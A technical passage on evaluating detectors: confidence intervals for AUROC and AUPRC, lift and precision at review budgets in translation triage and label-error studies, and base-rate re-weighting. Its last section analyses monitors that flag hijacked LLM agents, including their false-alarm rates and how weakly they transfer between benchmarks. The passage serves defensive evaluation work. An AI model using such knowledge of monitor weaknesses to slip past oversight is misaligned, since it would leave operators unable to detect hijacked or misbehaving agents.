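The uncertainty of an AUROC depends mostly on the size of the smaller class. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give its standard error as

SE = √[ (A(1 − A) + (P − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (C − 1)(Q₂ − A²)) / (P · C) ]

where A is the AUROC, P the number of errors and C the number of correct outputs. Q₁ is the chance that two random errors both score higher than one random correct output, and Q₂ is the chance that one random error scores higher than two random correct outputs. When nobody has measured these, Hanley and McNeil suggest the approximations Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A).

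For BERT-CRF's onset scores, A is 0.895, P is 265 and C is 10,720. Q₁ is then 0.810, Q₂ is 0.845, and the standard error is 0.013, which gives a 95% interval of 0.87 to 0.92. Halving the number of onsets would raise the standard error to 0.018, but halving the number of other tokens would leave it at 0.013. The formula assumes no ties, and *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2018) notes that the formula tends to understate the variance.

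Estimates of TPR are limited in the same way. Brabec and colleagues suggest calculating the required number of positives from a general bound such as Hoeffding's inequality. Under that inequality, 738 independent errors are enough to measure a TPR to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Finding that many errors takes about 31,000 tokens at a base rate of 2.4% and about 154,000 at Mistral's rate of 0.48%.

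For AUPRC, Boyd, Eng and Page (2013) compared several ways to compute an interval and recommend two simple ones. One of them, which the statistics program MedCalc uses, works on the scale logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)):

logit(AUPRC) ± 1.96 / √(P · AUPRC · (1 − AUPRC))

This gives 0.31 to 0.42 for BERT-CRF and 0.28 to 0.39 for the MLP. Each interval contains the other detector's score, but the detectors may still differ. Both scored the same tokens, so their areas tend to rise or fall together by chance, and the difference between them is less uncertain than the separate intervals suggest. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), the follow-up to Hanley and McNeil's paper, corrects for this correlation for AUROC.

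A check by Gupta and Buscaldi gives better evidence that the gap of 0.032 means little. They had chosen the ten layers where activations for hallucinated and factual text differed most, then retrained the MLP on ten layers picked at random. Its AUPRC rose from 0.330 to 0.380, higher than that of any detector in the first table, while its AUROC fell from 0.900 to 0.854. Switching to random layers thus changed AUPRC more than switching from the MLP to BERT-CRF did. Every result also comes from a single training run. On this evidence, the two detectors are about equally good at finding onsets.

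Gupta and Buscaldi also call BERT-CRF the best detector on SmolLM2 because its flagged onsets had a precision of 0.54, compared with 0.32 for the MLP. But its recall was only 0.23, while the MLP's was 0.39. That works out to about 113 flagged tokens for BERT-CRF and 320 for the MLP. Precision usually rises when a detector flags fewer tokens, so a fair comparison would let both flag the same number.

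The paper's main claim is that a second model can detect onsets at least as well as the model that wrote the answer. When Gemma 2 read SmolLM2's answers, the AUPRC was 0.471, with an interval of about 0.41 to 0.53. This lead over BERT-CRF's 0.362 is more convincing, unless the different tokenizer explains part of it. When SmolLM2 read Mistral's answers, the best AUPRC was 0.242 (interval about 0.15 to 0.37, with 57 onsets), compared with 0.221 for Mistral's own activations. Gupta and Buscaldi call this evidence preliminary.

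### Resampling whole answers

All of these intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat tokens as independent. The tokens of one wrong passage tend to get similar scores, and one false belief can produce several wrong passages in the same answer. In the example with 100 answers, the formula gives a standard error of 0.03 for an AUROC of 0.90 if the 50 wrong tokens count as 50 errors. If the five tokens of each passage always got the same score, the 50 tokens would amount to only ten errors, and the standard error would be about 0.065.

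The usual remedy is to bootstrap whole answers. An evaluator samples answers with replacement until the sample is as large as the test set, keeping each answer's tokens together, then computes the difference between the two detectors' metrics on that sample. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form a 95% confidence interval. This method accounts for the correlation between the two detectors and requires no assumption about how tokens within an answer are related. The interval is still unreliable if only a few answers contain errors.

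Min and colleagues used this kind of resampling, but only to check how much weight each critic should get when they combined the critics' labels for training. They resampled whole solutions 1,000 times and found an interval of 0.52 to 0.65 for o4-mini's weight on one dataset. They give no intervals for AUROC or AUPRC. Resampling problems would be safer than resampling solutions, because their test sets have two solutions to every problem and both may contain the same misunderstanding. AIME-2024 has only 30 problems, even though the solutions contain thousands of tokens.

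Resampling a test set doesn't show how much a detector would change if researchers retrained it. To measure that, they have to repeat the training with different random seeds and, in Gupta and Buscaldi's case, different layers.

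## Sending the riskiest translations to human review: precision, recall and lift in the top fraction

Marking suspicious tokens helps a person who is already reading an answer, but a team with tens of thousands of outputs first has to decide which ones to read. Precision, recall and lift in the top fraction of the ranking measure how many errors its reviewers will find in the time they have and how many they will miss.

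Pali is the classical language of the Theravada Buddhist canon, and few people can check a translation from it. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026) tests ways of ranking translations by risk. Three language models each translated 15,493 Pali passages into English, giving 46,479 translations to rank. The risk scores don't use any human translation, because Metzger wants the method to work on texts that nobody has translated yet. But Bhikkhu Sujato has translated all of these passages, so his version could help label the errors.

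The first risk score is the sum of three quantities, each rescaled to the same spread:

- source novelty, which is high when a passage has rare words, few stock formulas and little resemblance to other passages
- peer distance, which compares a translation's embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) with the average embedding of the other two models' translations
- source distance, which compares the embeddings of the translation and the Pali original

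### Estimating error rates from an oversampled set

Metzger labelled 3,000 of the translations. A random sample of that size would have included only about 32 of the 500 riskiest, too few to judge well the part of the ranking that reviewers would see first. Metzger therefore took all 500 and added 500 from each of five lower bands.

Three other language models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6) then compared each translation with the Pali and Sujato's version, without seeing the risk scores. A translation counted as wrong if at least two models found an error. The error counted as major if at least two judged that it materially changed the meaning, for example by reversing a negation or leaving out something essential.

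| Band of the risk ranking | Translations in the band | Labelled | Major errors found | Rate | Estimated major errors in the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 500 | 500 | 500 | 140 | 28.0% | 140 |
| Rest of the top 20% | 8,796 | 500 | 23 | 4.6% | 405 |
| 20–40% | 9,296 | 500 | 17 | 3.4% | 316 |
| 40–60% | 9,296 | 500 | 7 | 1.4% | 130 |
| 60–80% | 9,296 | 500 | 11 | 2.2% | 205 |
| Bottom 20% | 9,295 | 500 | 9 | 1.8% | 167 |
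| Total | 46,479 | 3,000 | 207 | | 1,363 |

Major errors make up 6.9% of the labelled set, but that is mainly because Metzger included so many risky translations. To estimate the rate in the whole corpus, an evaluator multiplies each band's error rate by the number of translations in the band and adds up the results:

estimated errors = Σ (translations in band) · (errors found in band) / (labels in band)

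Each labelled error among the 500 riskiest translations counts once, while each one in the next band counts 17.6 times, because the 500 labels there stand for 8,796 translations. The weighted total is 1,363 major errors, a base rate of 2.9%, so the lift for the 500 riskiest is 9.6 (9.7 if calculated from the rounded percentages). Without the weights, the base rate would be 6.9% and the lift only 4.1.

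The panel labelled all 500 of the riskiest translations, so the 140 errors found there add no sampling error to the estimated base rate. The uncertainty comes from the other bands, which were only sampled, and where the 67 errors found represent about 1,220 in total. Metzger gives a 95% interval of 2.3% to 3.5% for the base rate, which puts the lift between about 8 and 12.

The panel's labels are also imperfect. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, labelled 500 of the 3,000 items by hand and agreed with 85 of the 117 major errors the panel found among them. The panel missed only six of the 91 items Metzger considered major errors. This suggests that 2.9% is too high, but Metzger deliberately picked many disputed cases, so the agreement rate can't be applied to the whole corpus.

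### Why lift falls as the budget grows

Adding the bands from the top down gives the results for larger budgets:

| Reviewed | Recall | Precision | Lift | Highest possible lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 500 (1.1%) | 10.3% | 28.0% | 9.6 | 34 |
| Top 20% | 40.0% | 5.9% | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Top 40% | 63.2% | 4.6% | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Top 60% | 72.7% | 3.6% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Top 80% | 87.7% | 3.2% | 1.1 | 1.3 |

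To see where the last column comes from, suppose that P of N outputs are errors and that Pₖ of them are among the top k. Lift is precision divided by the base rate, and rearranging the four numbers gives a second form:

lift = (Pₖ / k) / (P / N) = (Pₖ / P) / (k / N)

Lift is therefore also recall divided by the reviewed fraction. For the top 40%, that is 63.2 / 40, or 1.6. Since recall can't exceed 1, lift can't exceed one over the reviewed fraction. It also can't exceed 1/π, so the lower of the two limits applies. The limits are equal when the number of reviews, k, equals the number of errors, P.

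Lift divided by its maximum equals precision when there are fewer reviews than errors, and recall when there are more. The lift of 9.6 is 28% of the maximum for 500 reviews, and the lift of 1.6 is 63% of the maximum for the top 40%. A perfect ranking's lift would fall from 34 at 500 reviews to 2.5 at the top 40%, so lift is hard to interpret without the review budget.

A detector can also have a high lift and still miss most of the errors. Despite the lift of 9.6, reviewing the 500 riskiest translations would leave about 90% of the major errors in the corpus.

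Because lift is cumulative, it can hide where the ranking stops helping. The lift of 1.6 for the top 40% comes mostly from the first half of that range. In the second half, the error rate is 3.4%, only 1.2 times the base rate. A reviewer would read 3.6 translations for each major error among the riskiest 500, 22 in the rest of the top fifth and 29 in the next fifth. In the lower three bands, the average is about 56. The error rates in those bands are 1.4%, 2.2% and 1.8%, which don't fall in order, though their confidence intervals overlap.

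### Lifts at different base rates

Lift also changes with the definition of an error. Counting minor errors as well as major ones raises the base rate in the Pali corpus to 12.2%. Precision in the 500 riskiest translations rises from 28.0% to 49.6%, but lift falls from 9.6 to 4.1. With a base rate of 12.2%, no ranking could have a lift above 8.2, so the lower lift is not by itself evidence that the score is poor at finding errors in general.

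An image annotation tool shows how this can affect a comparison between two datasets. *From Bounding Boxes to Visual Reasoning* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents software in which one model draws labelled boxes around parts of an image, people correct them, and a second model, the verifier, estimates the chance that each box is defective. Annotators can then recheck the riskiest boxes first. The verifier learns from boxes that the software deliberately damages by moving them or swapping their labels.

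Zhang and colleagues tested the verifier on flowcharts and screenshots of mobile apps. On flowcharts, the lift settled at 2.89 for budgets of 1%, 5% and 10%. On screenshots, the lift at 1% peaked at 3.69, while the lifts at 5% and 10% reached 2.95 and 2.35. Zhang and colleagues attribute the equal lifts on flowcharts to a relatively uniform distribution of errors, and take the higher peak on screenshots as a sign that the verifier separates errors better there.

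A simpler explanation is that 2.89 is the maximum possible lift on flowcharts. If 34.6% of the flowchart boxes were defective, 1/π would be 2.89, and a verifier whose top tenth contained only defective boxes would have exactly this lift at all three budgets. The peak of 3.69 on screenshots would also be the maximum if 27.1% of the boxes there were defective. At that base rate, the screenshot lifts at 5% and 10% correspond to a precision of 80% and 64%, compared with 100% on flowcharts. The verifier would then be better on flowcharts, even though its peak lift is lower there. This is only an inference, because Zhang and colleagues give no base rates next to the lifts, but it would explain why the flowchart lift is the same at all three budgets.

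They also write that a 10% review budget catches a large fraction of the true errors. Multiplying lift by the reviewed fraction gives a recall of 29% on flowcharts and 24% on screenshots, so most defective boxes would go unreviewed.

### Recall when the budget is smaller than the number of errors

The best score in the Pali study came from GEMBA, a method in which a language model is given a text and its translation and rates the translation from 0 to 100. Metzger averaged the ratings of three models. Among the 3,000 labelled items, the 10% with the worst ratings contained 81.6% of the major errors, with a precision of 56.3%. The AUROC was 0.970.

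These results are for the oversampled set, so precision in the whole corpus may be much lower. For example, with a 20% budget, a simpler score that combines source novelty and peer distance had a precision of 24.5% in the labelled set but an estimated 8.9% in the corpus. Its recall was 71.0% in the set and 60.6% in the corpus. Metzger reports GEMBA's results only for the set. If GEMBA's threshold for the top 10% flagged the same share of major errors and the same share of other translations in the corpus as in the set, its precision in the corpus would be about 34%.

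The same three models gave the ratings and labelled the errors, so the shared mistakes that Santilli and colleagues warned about may inflate the AUROC. The 500 items that Metzger labelled by hand provide a check. On those, the AUROC was 0.924, and the 10% with the worst ratings contained 47.3% of the major errors, down from 81.6%. Metzger attributes the drop to the switch from model to human labels.

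Much of it is arithmetic, though. The top 10% of the larger set holds 300 items, and the set has 207 errors, so a perfect ranking would find them all. The top 10% of the smaller set holds 50 items, and the set has 91 errors, so even a perfect ranking would find only 54.9% of them. The 50 items with the worst ratings included 43 major errors, a precision of 86%, so there was little room to do better.

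A fairer comparison sets the number of reviews in proportion to the number of errors. In the smaller set, 100 reviews for 91 errors gave a recall of 73.6%. The same proportion in the larger set would be about 227 reviews. Recall in that set was 59.4% after 150 reviews and 81.6% after 300, so the two results look similar. The lower AUROC is better evidence that the score agrees less well with a human than with the panel. However, Metzger chose many of the 500 items because models disagreed about them, so some of the decline may be due to harder items.

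Metzger also tested GEMBA with raters closer in strength to the translators, and no model rated its own translations. The AUROC fell to 0.885 against the panel's labels and 0.789 against Metzger's own. A team that translates with the strongest available model would probably get results closer to these.

### Short lists and tied scores

When k is small, precision at k can vary a lot by chance. If a detector's true precision is 28%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points for 500 reviews, 6 for 50 and 14 for 10. Dividing by a small base rate makes lift look even less stable. At the Pali base rate of 2.9%, finding one more error in a list of ten adds 10 points to precision and 3.4 to lift. Ten translations picked at random would include at least one major error, and so have a lift of 3.4 or more, about a quarter of the time.

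The screenshot results of Zhang and colleagues may be an example. Lift at a 1% budget was 1.58 in the first round of annotation and between 3.16 and 3.69 in later rounds. A list of seven boxes would give these three values if three, six or seven of them were defective and the base rate were 27.1%. In that case, a single box accounts for all the variation in the later rounds.

Because k must be a whole number, the fraction reviewed in a very small set can differ noticeably from the budget. Zhang and colleagues round up, so a 10% budget for 23 boxes means three boxes, or 13% of the set. They use the actual 13% to compute lift. Dividing recall by the nominal 10% would make the lift 30% too high.

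Tied scores make precision ambiguous when the review budget runs out partway through a group of equal scores. Suppose reviewers can check 200 of 1,000 outputs. Of these outputs, 120 have the highest score, including 60 errors, and 200 have the next highest, also including 60 errors. The reviewers check the first group and then have time for 80 of the second. Depending on which 80 they pick, they find between 60 and 120 errors in total, so precision at 200 can range from 30% to 60% for the same detector.

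The usual solution is to count the expected number of errors. If m places remain for a tied group of g outputs with e errors, the expected number found in those places is m · e / g. Here that is 80 · 60 / 200 = 24, which makes precision 84/200, or 42%. An evaluator who instead takes the first 200 rows of a sorted file may get a result that depends on the order of the tied rows.

### Lift at the number of errors

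Researchers who look for wrong labels in datasets have the same review problem, except that human annotators made the mistakes. *Detecting Label Errors in Token Classification Data* (Wang and Mueller, 2022) uses CoNLL-2003, a set of news sentences in which annotators had marked each word as part of the name of a person, place, organisation or something else, or as not part of a name. Earlier researchers had corrected the test set by hand and found that 186 of its sentences (5.38%) had at least one wrong label.

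Wang and Mueller ranked whole sentences rather than words, because a reviewer has to read the sentence to judge a word's label. Their best method scores each sentence by the lowest probability that a trained model assigns to any of its word labels. They compared it with ten other ways of combining the word scores, using AUROC, AUPRC and lift in the top T sentences, where T is the number of mislabelled sentences (184 in the main experiment).

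Setting k to the number of errors has a useful property. Precision and recall then have the same denominator, so they are equal, and both are lift times the base rate. A perfect ranking scores 1 on both. For the most-suspicious-word method, the lift was 9.02, out of a possible 18.6 or so, which means that reading 184 sentences would turn up about 89 of the 184 mislabelled ones. These are the results for three of the methods, using the same model's predictions:

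| Sentence score | AUROC | AUPRC | Lift at the number of errors | Mislabelled sentences among the top 184 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most suspicious word | 0.906 | 0.436 | 9.02 | 89 |
| Number of flagged words, ties broken by the most suspicious one | 0.903 | 0.380 | 7.80 | 77 |
| Number of words where model and label disagree | 0.864 | 0.342 | 7.19 | 71 |

The first two methods have almost the same AUROC, but a reviewer would find 12 more mislabelled sentences with the first. A variant that also gives some weight to the other suspicious words raised the lift from 9.02 to 9.83, or about eight more sentences, while its AUROC was slightly lower, at 0.904. (The variant works from the gap between the probability of the given label and that of the model's preferred label, and Wang and Mueller tuned one of its settings.)

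However, nobody knows the number of errors before reviewing, so only researchers with a fully corrected dataset can use this budget. The lifts also still aren't comparable between datasets. Lad and Mueller (2023), in *Estimating label quality and errors in semantic segmentation data via any model*, built three sets of street images with a label for every pixel, and added mistakes to 20%, 30% and 20% of the images. Lift in these sets can't exceed about 5, 3.3 and 5, so even a perfect ranking of the images would have a lower lift than the 9.02 for sentences. Precision at the number of errors would be better for this comparison because its maximum is always 1, though a random ranking would still score 20% or 30% on the images and only 5% on the sentences.

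### Equal AUROC, different numbers of errors found

Sabbaghan and Caragea (2026) report a larger comparison in *B-CARE*. Their task is stance detection, in which a model classifies a text as favouring a target such as vaccination, opposing it or taking no position. They used three language models as classifiers on four datasets, for 12 combinations, and ranked each classifier's outputs by their risk of being wrong.

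Their method asks another language model, Llama 3.3, how strongly the text supports each possible stance, from 0 for no evidence to 3 for strong evidence. Llama isn't told which stance the classifier chose. The risk score is

risk = evidence for the strongest other stance − evidence for the chosen stance

which has only seven possible values, from −3 to 3. Sabbaghan and Caragea therefore count expected errors when a tie crosses the end of the budget. They call recall in the top fraction "ErrorCapture". The table shows the means over the 12 combinations for B-CARE and six of the 13 methods they compared it with:

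| Risk score | AUROC | Errors found at 10% | at 20% | at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-CARE | 0.735 | 23.9% | 41.1% | 54.4% |
| Classifier's highest class probability (low means risky) | 0.719 | 20.3% | 37.5% | 51.3% |
| B-CARE, but Llama sees the chosen stance | 0.710 | 23.3% | 39.1% | 53.6% |
| Disagreement with the other two classifiers | 0.656 | 21.4% | 36.6% | 49.1% |
| Chosen stance isn't the one with the most evidence | 0.654 | 22.6% | 38.5% | 48.3% |
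| B-CARE's method with the classifier rating its own evidence | 0.638 | 17.7% | 32.9% | 45.8% |
| Llama judges directly whether the chosen stance is right | 0.638 | 15.1% | 31.2% | 44.6% |

The last two methods have the same mean AUROC, but at a 10% review budget the first finds 17.7% of the errors and the second finds 15.1%, so the first finds about a sixth more. The gap narrows to 1.7 points at 20% and 1.2 at 30%. In relative terms, the choice between them therefore matters most to teams that can review only a small share of translations.

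The two disagreement scores have AUROCs of 0.656 and 0.654. The one that compares the chosen stance with the evidence finds more errors at budgets of 10% and 20%, and the one that compares classifiers finds more at 30%. The score from showing Llama the chosen stance has a lower AUROC than the classifier's own probability but finds more errors at all three budgets.

None of these differences is large compared with the variation between datasets. For B-CARE, the share of errors found at 10% had a standard deviation of 8 points over the 12 combinations. The differences can still be meaningful because every method ranked the same decisions, but Sabbaghan and Caragea report confidence intervals only for differences in AUROC.

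In a separate test, they compared B-CARE with the probability Llama gave to the chosen stance. Mean AUROC was 0.760 for B-CARE and 0.761 for the probability. At a 20% budget, B-CARE found 44.4% of the errors and the probability found 42.8%, but the probability had the better risk-coverage area. B-CARE may be slightly better among the riskiest decisions and Llama's probability among the safest.

The shares in the table also depend on the base rate. On one dataset of tweets, the classifier Mistral Small got 550 of 1,249 decisions wrong, or 44%. A 20% budget covers 250 decisions, so no ranking could find more than 45.5% of the errors. B-CARE found 227 errors, a precision of 91% and a recall of 41.3%, which is close to that maximum. Ranking by the entropy of the classifier's probabilities found 133, a precision of 53% and a recall of 24.2%.

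The two methods also found partly different errors. On these tweets, B-CARE found 135 errors that entropy missed, entropy found 41 that B-CARE missed, and both found 92. Over all 12 combinations, the two lists together contained 55.5% of the errors on average, but reading both exceeds the 20% budget. Averaging the two rankings is a fairer way to combine them. It raised mean AUROC from 0.735 for B-CARE alone to 0.760, though it made the ranking worse on all three combinations that use this tweet dataset.

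### From errors found to errors fixed

A team may care less about the review queue than about the quality of the outputs that people finally see. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, measure this for the moderation of online comments. A model classifies every comment, a person reviews a fixed share of them, and the measure is the accuracy of the two together. They assume that the reviewer is always right. In the notation used here, the result is

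accuracy after review = 1 − π · (1 − recall at k)

and the gain over the model alone is precision at k times the reviewed fraction. For one model and one budget, this puts detectors in the same order as precision, recall and lift do, but the result shows how much the review improves the final product. In the Pali corpus, 97.1% of translations have no major error. Correcting the errors among the riskiest 500 would raise that to 97.4%, and correcting those in the top 40% would raise it to 98.9%. When errors are rare, a high lift can therefore go with a tiny gain in accuracy. Whether the gain is worth the work depends on how much harm a wrong translation does.

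The assumption that reviewers fix every error they see is generous. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, object that some errors are obvious but hard to repair, and a reviewer's time may be better spent elsewhere. They propose ranking answers by

review value = risk · repairability · impact / cost of review

Repairability runs from 0 to 1. It is set to 1 for a wrong number whose correct value is in a cited table, and to 0.09 for an answer that overstates the scope of its evidence. Suppose an overstated answer has a risk of 0.9 and an impact of 2, while a suspected wrong number has a risk of 0.6 and an impact of 1. With equal review costs, their review values are 0.16 and 0.60, so the suspected wrong number is reviewed first despite its lower risk.

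Park and colleagues tested this on 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims. They had deliberately made half of the answers wrong, in five known ways. With a 20% budget, reviewers could read 144 answers, so at least 60% of the 360 wrong answers would go unread. Ranking by risk left 60.5% of them unread, and ranking by review value left 60.0%. The two rankings therefore had almost the same precision, recall and lift, and both were close to the best possible.

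The two queues differed in which wrong answers they contained. The risk queue included about 43 that a fixed rule could repair from the evidence, and the review-value queue included about 102. After these repairs, 88% of the wrong answers were still wrong with the risk queue and 72% with the review-value queue. In a second test, both queues used the same risk estimates from a stronger verifier. Multiplying risk by repairability reduced the share of answers still wrong from 77% to 60%, the lowest possible value.

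The size of this gain depends heavily on the test's design. Park and colleagues assigned a repairability value to each type of error, and the rules that decide whether a repair succeeds also depend mostly on the type. For example, all wrong numbers and reversed directions count as repairable, and all overstated scopes and wrong conclusions count as unrepairable. They acknowledge this connection and describe the result as limited to a controlled benchmark. When they randomly changed the repairability values by up to 0.3, review value still did better in 84% of trials.

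A more serious concern is that Park and colleagues' measure gives no credit for withholding a wrong conclusion, which protects the reader without any repair. In their main test, the review-value queue left unread every overstated scope and 62.5% of the wrong conclusions, the error type with the highest impact rating. Weighted by impact, more wrongness remained than with the risk queue. A team that can only correct answers should include repairability in its ranking, but a team that can also withhold them should probably rank by risk times impact instead.

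## Detecting hijacked agents when attacks are rare: from a test set to the expected base rate

Metzger could estimate how many errors reviewers would find because the labelled translations came from a known corpus. Researchers who build security detectors rarely have such a corpus. They collect attacks and normal cases in whatever numbers they can get, while the share of attacks among real cases is usually small and unknown. To find out how useful a detector would be, they have to calculate its precision at a base rate different from their test set's.

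Language-model agents carry out tasks by calling tools such as mail clients and web browsers, and an outsider can hijack an agent to make it work towards someone else's goal. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested detectors that score the record of each finished run. The positives here are hijacked runs instead of errors.

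They also audited eleven earlier evaluations of such detectors. In test sets that mixed both classes, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the examples, and no evaluation varied that share. Their main test set is balanced, with 831 hijacked runs and 825 negatives.

### A good AUROC and mostly false alerts

The table shows three of their detectors. The logistic regression uses simple features, such as how often the agent called each tool. The GRU is a small neural network that processes the tool calls in order. AlignmentCheck is an existing monitor that uses a language model, here Llama 3.3 70B, to check whether each action serves the user's request. The precision at a base rate of 50% follows from the recall and the FPR.

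| | Logistic regression | GRU | AlignmentCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.879 | 0.936 | 0.856 |
| Recall | 0.771 | 0.682 | 0.847 |
| FPR | 0.192 | 0.045 | 0.221 |
| Precision at a base rate of 50% | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Precision at a base rate of 2% | 0.076 | 0.238 | 0.073 |
| False alerts per true alert at 2% | 12.2 | 3.2 | 12.7 |

The formula for precision reproduces the figures for the logistic regression. At a base rate of 2%, 1,000 runs include 20 hijacked runs and 980 others. The detector flags 0.771 · 20 = 15.4 of the hijacked runs and 0.192 · 980 = 188.2 of the others. Precision is therefore 15.4 / 203.6, or 0.076, with 12.2 false alerts for each true one. At a base rate of 0.1%, precision is 0.004, with about 250 false alerts for each true one.

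For half of the alerts to be correct at the same recall, the FPR would have to fall from 0.192 to 0.016 at a base rate of 2%, and to 0.0008 at 0.1%.

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion alarms

Security researchers have known about this problem since *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000, expanded from a 1999 paper) applied Bayes' theorem to systems that search computer logs for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy and forgetting how rare the condition is. In Axelsson's example, a medical test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

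For intrusion detection, Axelsson assumed a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which affects ten records. The base rate is then 20 in a million, or 0.002%. These are the resulting precisions:

| Intrusions detected | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

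Missing three in ten intrusions lowers precision by only eight points, while a hundredfold increase in the FPR makes the alarms almost worthless. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits what an intrusion detection system can do. The argument also depends on how many false alarms people will tolerate. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most would stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms were false.

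### Re-weighting a test set

To get from a test set with base rate π to an expected base rate π₀, an evaluator can keep every case and count each negative w times, where

w = (π / (1 − π)) · ((1 − π₀) / π₀)

For the balanced test set and a base rate of 2%, w is 49.4. The logistic regression flagged about 641 hijacked runs and 158 negatives. After weighting, the 158 false alerts count as about 7,800, so precision is 641 / (641 + 7,800), which is again 0.076. For a single threshold, this calculation is equivalent to the precision formula.

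Using the same weight at every threshold gives the re-weighted average precision that Siblini, Fréry and colleagues proposed in *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019). Abbasi and colleagues report 0.523 for the logistic regression at a base rate of 10%, 0.232 at 2% and 0.156 at 1%. For the GRU, they report 0.699, 0.382 and 0.265 at the same base rates.

F1 can be re-weighted too, as in *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a paper on sparse autoencoders:

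F1(π₀) = 2 · TPR / (1 + TPR + FPR · (1 − π₀) / π₀)

AlignmentCheck has a higher F1 than the GRU at a base rate of 50% (0.82 versus 0.79) but a lower one at 2% (0.13 versus 0.35). Someone who picked a detector by F1 on the balanced test set would therefore choose AlignmentCheck, which raises four times as many false alerts per true alert as the GRU in use.

The reference base rate should be close to the one users will encounter. Siblini and colleagues compared how different metrics ranked 30 models on each of four datasets with fewer than 1% positives. When they re-weighted AUPRC to a base rate of 50%, its rankings were closer to those of AUROC than to those of the original AUPRC. A reference of 50% makes results comparable between datasets, but it removes most of the weight that AUPRC gives to false alarms, and that weight is why people choose AUPRC when positives are rare.

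(Re-weighting corrects the evaluation only. If a detector states probabilities, those need a correction of their own for the new base rate.)

### Why discarding positives is worse

Abbasi and colleagues first tried removing hijacked runs until the test set had the intended base rate. For the logistic regression at a 2% base rate, this made the confidence interval 2.46 times wider than re-weighting did.

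With 825 negatives, a test set with a base rate of 2% can include only 17 of the 831 hijacked runs. The standard error of a recall of 0.771 is 0.015 with 831 runs and 0.10 with 17. The uncertainty in precision grows less than that in recall because precision also depends on the FPR, which is still estimated from all 825 negatives. A rough calculation suggests that precision at the logistic regression's threshold would become about twice as uncertain, in line with the reported factor. At a base rate of 0.1%, the method fails because less than one hijacked run would remain.

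Removing negatives to make positives more common also makes the estimates noisy. Brabec and colleagues used an image classifier to find pictures of agamas, a kind of lizard, which made up one in 1,000 images. To reach a base rate of 1%, they discarded nine-tenths of the other images at random, and repeated this 30 times. The precision-recall curves varied considerably between repetitions, although each reduced set still had 5,000 images. Averaging over many repetitions removes this noise. When Siblini and colleagues averaged 1,000 repetitions on credit card transactions, the mean was very close to the result of their formula, which takes one calculation.

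Re-weighting can't make up for having few negatives. One detector, a classifier that reads the full text of each run, flagged none of the 825 negatives, but its FPR could still be as high as 0.004. (Abbasi and colleagues attribute its near-perfect results to the way the synthetic runs were generated.) Its precision is therefore at least 0.77 at a base rate of 2%, but this lower bound falls to about 0.15 at a base rate of 0.1%.

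### Which negatives are in the test set

The FPR is an average over different kinds of negatives, and a detector may find some much harder than others. In the balanced test set, 600 of the negatives are ordinary runs and 225 are hard negatives, the usual name for negatives that are difficult to tell from positives. The logistic regression flagged 11.8% of the ordinary runs and 38.7% of the hard ones. At a base rate of 2%, its precision depends on the mix:

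| Negatives | FPR | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs only | 0.118 | 0.117 |
| The test set's mix, 27% hard | 0.192 | 0.076 |
| Hard negatives only | 0.387 | 0.039 |

Switching from ordinary to hard negatives cuts precision to a third. With only ordinary negatives, the base rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.6% to lower precision as much. A figure such as "precision at 2%" is therefore incomplete without a description of the negatives.

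If an evaluator knows the FPR for each kind, the negatives can be re-weighted as well:

FPR = Σ (share of negatives of this kind) · (FPR for this kind)

A team that expects 5% of its negatives to be hard would get an FPR of 0.13 and a precision of 0.11. Abbasi and colleagues recommend reporting the FPR for each kind of negative, which makes this calculation possible.

The calculation can't account for kinds of cases that the test set lacks. Abbasi and colleagues also ran AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, on the same test set and on recorded runs from a second benchmark, AgentDojo. It caught 87% of the hijacked runs in the test set and 88% in AgentDojo, but it flagged 31.3% of the negatives in the test set and only 3.8% in AgentDojo. If 2% of runs are hijacked, these rates imply precisions of 0.054 and 0.32. The AgentDojo precision has a wide interval, from 0.20 to 0.59,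 because it is based on about 15 false alarms.

The logistic regression did much worse when moved to AgentDojo. At its original threshold, it flagged 22.5% of the hijacked runs and 22.4% of the others. When TPR equals FPR, precision equals the base rate, so at a 2% base rate, 2% of its alerts would be correct instead of the 7.6% forecast from the first benchmark.

### Metrics at a fixed operating point

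A user who already knows which part of the ranking matters can fix one rate and measure another. Partial AUROC averages over a range of FPRs, whereas these metrics describe a single point. For the best of the three simulated classifiers of Richardson and colleagues, with an AUROC of 0.86, three common ones are:

| Metric | Base rate 50% | Base rate 10% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR at an FPR of 1% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
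| FPR at 95% recall | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Precision at 90% recall | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.02 |

TPR at a fixed FPR and FPR at a fixed recall carry over from one base rate to another, provided that the score distributions within each class stay the same. Precision at a fixed recall doesn't, but a reader who knows the test set's base rate can convert it. If P is the precision at recall R, then

FPR = R · ((1 − P) / P) · (π / (1 − π))

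and this FPR gives the precision at any other base rate.

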